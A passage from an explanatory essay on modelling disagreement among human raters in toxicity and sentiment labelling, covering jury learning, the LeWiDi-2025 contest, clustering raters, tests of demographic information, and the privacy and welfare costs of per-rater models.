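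The 13.6% change in decisions can't be attributed to the jury's make-up alone. The classifier had learned combined labels, while the jury model predicted each rater's label, so some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's raters. Running such a jury through the same model would have separated the effect of the jury's make-up from the effect of switching models.

### Testing models against individual people

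Gordon and colleagues also cite their 2021 finding that a toxicity model scored 0.95 on ROC AUC when tested the usual way, against combined labels, but 0.73 once they took account of raters outside the majority. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Better training can't close the whole gap, because a model that gives one answer per comment must give an answer that some people reject whenever people disagree.

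Predicting each person's ratings separately removes that limit. In the jury learning tests, a standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points. The average error fell to 0.81 for a version of the jury model given raters' groups but not their identities, and to 0.61 for the full model. Between the standard classifier and the full model, the error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65, the largest drop of any racial group reported. The error for Asian raters fell from 0.83 to 0.62, so the full model was almost equally accurate for both groups.

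*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent contest in which 15 teams tried to predict disagreement on four datasets. One task was to predict the spread of answers to each item, and the other was to predict each rater's own answer.

To score the spread of yes-or-no answers, they added up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. If people split 60/40 and a model predicts 80/20, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For rating scales, the score also depends on how far apart the answers are. If everyone answers 5, a model that predicts 4 for everyone is off by 1, and one that predicts 1 is off by 4. For individual predictions, they counted the share of wrong answers or, on scales, measured the average miss as a share of the scale's length. The individual results were:

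| Judgement | Raters | Error if the model always gives the most common answer | Best team's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model that received as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit in its prompt, followed by the new item. When its builders tested it with parts removed, they found that the earlier answers helped a lot and demographic details hardly at all. The second-placed team, DeMeVa, used only ten earlier answers per rater. The top three teams all predicted each rater's answer first, then counted the predictions to estimate the spread of answers. Keeping raters separate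 therefore seems to help even when a developer only wants soft labels.

The largest improvements came on the two least social tasks, where the same four people had rated hundreds of items and written reasons for their answers. The leading systems used those reasons, which a platform would rarely have. On irony, only the winner did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that irony was hard because it had many raters, but the sarcasm data had more raters and fewer answers from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony). Another possibility is that people's earlier answers on the six-point sarcasm scale show how they use the scale, which helps to predict their next score even if it reveals little about their sense of sarcasm.

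Everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore shows that models can predict the judgements of people they were trained on, but it didn't test predictions for new people, which a platform would need for nearly all its users.

### Grouping raters who agree

A developer who has few answers per person can group people with similar views. Davani and colleagues suggested this, and Belay and colleagues developed a version in May 2026 that needs no demographic information. For each pair of raters, they calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, on the items both have rated. They treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between the two raters and use a standard algorithm to sort all the raters into a fixed number of clusters, usually three. Each cluster's majority answer becomes a label, and the model learns one output per cluster.

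Only 15 of the 40 datasets had enough raters to need grouping into clusters. The clearest comparison is between two versions of the shared-encoder model, one with an output per rater and one with an output per cluster. The cluster version scored higher on 11 of the 15 datasets, with a median gain of 2 points.

Three sentiment datasets gained much more, between 19 and 37 points, but two of those gains look inflated. For Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, the model trained on majority labels scored 23.5 and 26.5. A program that always gave the most common answer would score almost the same, so these models probably failed to learn the task. The per-rater version scored only 25.1 on Nigerian Pidgin. One rater there supplied 46% of the labels and another less than 4%, and clustering helps most with this kind of imbalance.

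These scores measure only how well a vote between the outputs matches majority labels, so whether clustering helps models represent minorities remains untested. Belay and colleagues also present clustering as a way to save computing power. It does use less than separate models for each rater, but a shared encoder already avoids most of that extra computation.

The ten raters show what each approach can represent. Assume that every model has learned from plenty of answers and gives each person the usual answer of their group or cluster. Ten people and three kinds of post make 30 answers to predict:

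| Model | Predicted objectors | Correct answers | People it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | Nobody | 18 | A, B, C, E, F |
| By church membership | A, B, C, D on everything | 24 | D, E, F |
| By agreement, two clusters | A, B, C, E on everything | 28 | E, F |
| By individual | Each person's own pattern | 30 | Nobody |

The model based on church membership is wrong about D every time, because D belongs to the church and objects to nothing. The model based on agreement groups E with A, B and C because E mostly gives the same answers as they do. It is wrong only about swearing, where E and F differ from the rest of their clusters. As with the clusters from Gürkan and Suchow's consensus model, the answers don't show that A, B, C and E share a culture.

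The ranking changes if data are scarce. If F has rated only one post and clicked the wrong button, a model of F alone learns the mistake, while a cluster's majority outvotes it. If a new church member joins without having rated anything, the individual and cluster models have no basis for predicting their judgements. The group-based model can still predict that they will object to the joke, which is right three times in four in this invented pool. The main dispute about jury learning is whether real groups differ enough to make such predictions worthwhile.

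### How much a demographic label reveals

An operator who reserves a jury seat for a Black woman may assume that whoever fills it speaks for Black women. Inferring an individual's views from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy, and Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group information helps a model that already has each person's own answers. They added a layer, shared by everyone of the same gender, between the encoder and the individual outputs. They did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. For comparison, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

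The random groups worked as well as the real ones. For women, the score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant for any of the four characteristics.

This doesn't contradict the drop from 0.90 to 0.81 that Gordon and colleagues found when they added group information. They compared their model with a classifier that had learned combined labels and had no information about raters, so some of the improvement may have come from training on individual labels and not from the groups.

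Group information might still help with people who haven't rated anything. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans, across five tasks: judging intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

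When the texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the rater's number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no real difference. When the raters were new, demographics hardly helped.

A further test showed why demographics had seemed useful. The improvement came mainly from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The model showed no consistent improvement for combinations that many raters shared, which suggests it had learned to recognise particular people and almost nothing about how groups judge.

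These results are a strong objection to any system that predicts a group's view from its label. They apply less directly to jury learning, which fills each seat with a model of a real rater. A seat for a church member will sometimes go to someone like D, and the program shows the operator where each juror falls within the group. But the operator can ignore that display, and the final verdict still leaves out the disagreement.

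A jury's composition can matter even when group membership only weakly predicts opinion. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another find a comment toxic. Knowing someone's group lets us guess their answer correctly only 55% of the time, but a majority vote in each group gives opposite verdicts. These verdicts reflect a real difference between the groups, but each one misrepresents the views of 45% of its group.

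Both studies by Orlikowski and colleagues used only American raters and left out religion, so they provide little evidence about differences between countries or faiths, where a cultural standard might be easier to detect. In the 2025 contest, a team with a smaller language model found nationality and ethnicity the most useful demographic details. The evidence within the United States is mixed. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, demographics improved predictions, while raters' identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. *Beyond Demographics* leaves open whether the datasets or the model designs explain the conflict.

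### The price of keeping every rater

If demographics are a poor substitute for people's own answers, developers need many answers from each person, which they often don't have. GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, had 82 raters, but 29 of them contributed fewer than 1,000 labels to the training data, and six contributed fewer than 100. On average, raters saw fear in 1.6% of comments, so 100 labels would include only one or two examples of it. Davani and colleagues' per-rater model beat the majority-label model on two of six emotions, and on four after they removed raters with 1,000 labels or fewer.

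Removing people in this way favours those with the time to label thousands of items. Davani and colleagues also suggest keeping only the outputs that perform best, but they warn that choosing raters who agree more with the majority would exclude dissenters. If a developer takes "best" to mean closest to the majority label, following the suggestion could exclude dissenters without the developer noticing.

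Privacy is harder to protect when a model imitates identifiable people. A jury model may need data on raters' sexual orientation, and its predictions amount to a record of what each rater would find hateful. Removing names is not enough, since an unusual combination of characteristics can identify someone. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues point out that a larger pool protects raters only if the developer also combines their predictions effectively. But combining predictions can hide a minority's view, so protecting raters' privacy can conflict with keeping minority views visible.

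Giving gay or Muslim raters more say about posts that attack them also means asking them to read such posts. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats can cause psychological harm, especially when the work is badly paid. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support. A per-rater model can reuse people's answers, which might spare them from reading every new insult, but they still have to supply the original ratings. Members of small groups would each have to do more of this work. Even in the large toxicity dataset, Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the jury seats that moderators requested because too few raters had the required combination of characteristics.

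Finally, Gordon and colleagues make the developer responsible for choosing the jury, and acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. A company might also blame the jury for decisions the company should answer for. The researchers propose that companies publish the make-up of their juries, let the people affected challenge it, and offer a public version in which anyone can try a different jury.

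Publication would show which jurors an operator chose, but not always why. Most of the moderators in the study said they wanted diverse or equal representation. Three said that how much voice they gave a group depended partly on whether they expected it to find the same content toxic as other groups would. An operator who selects jurors by how they are expected to judge is also choosing the verdict.
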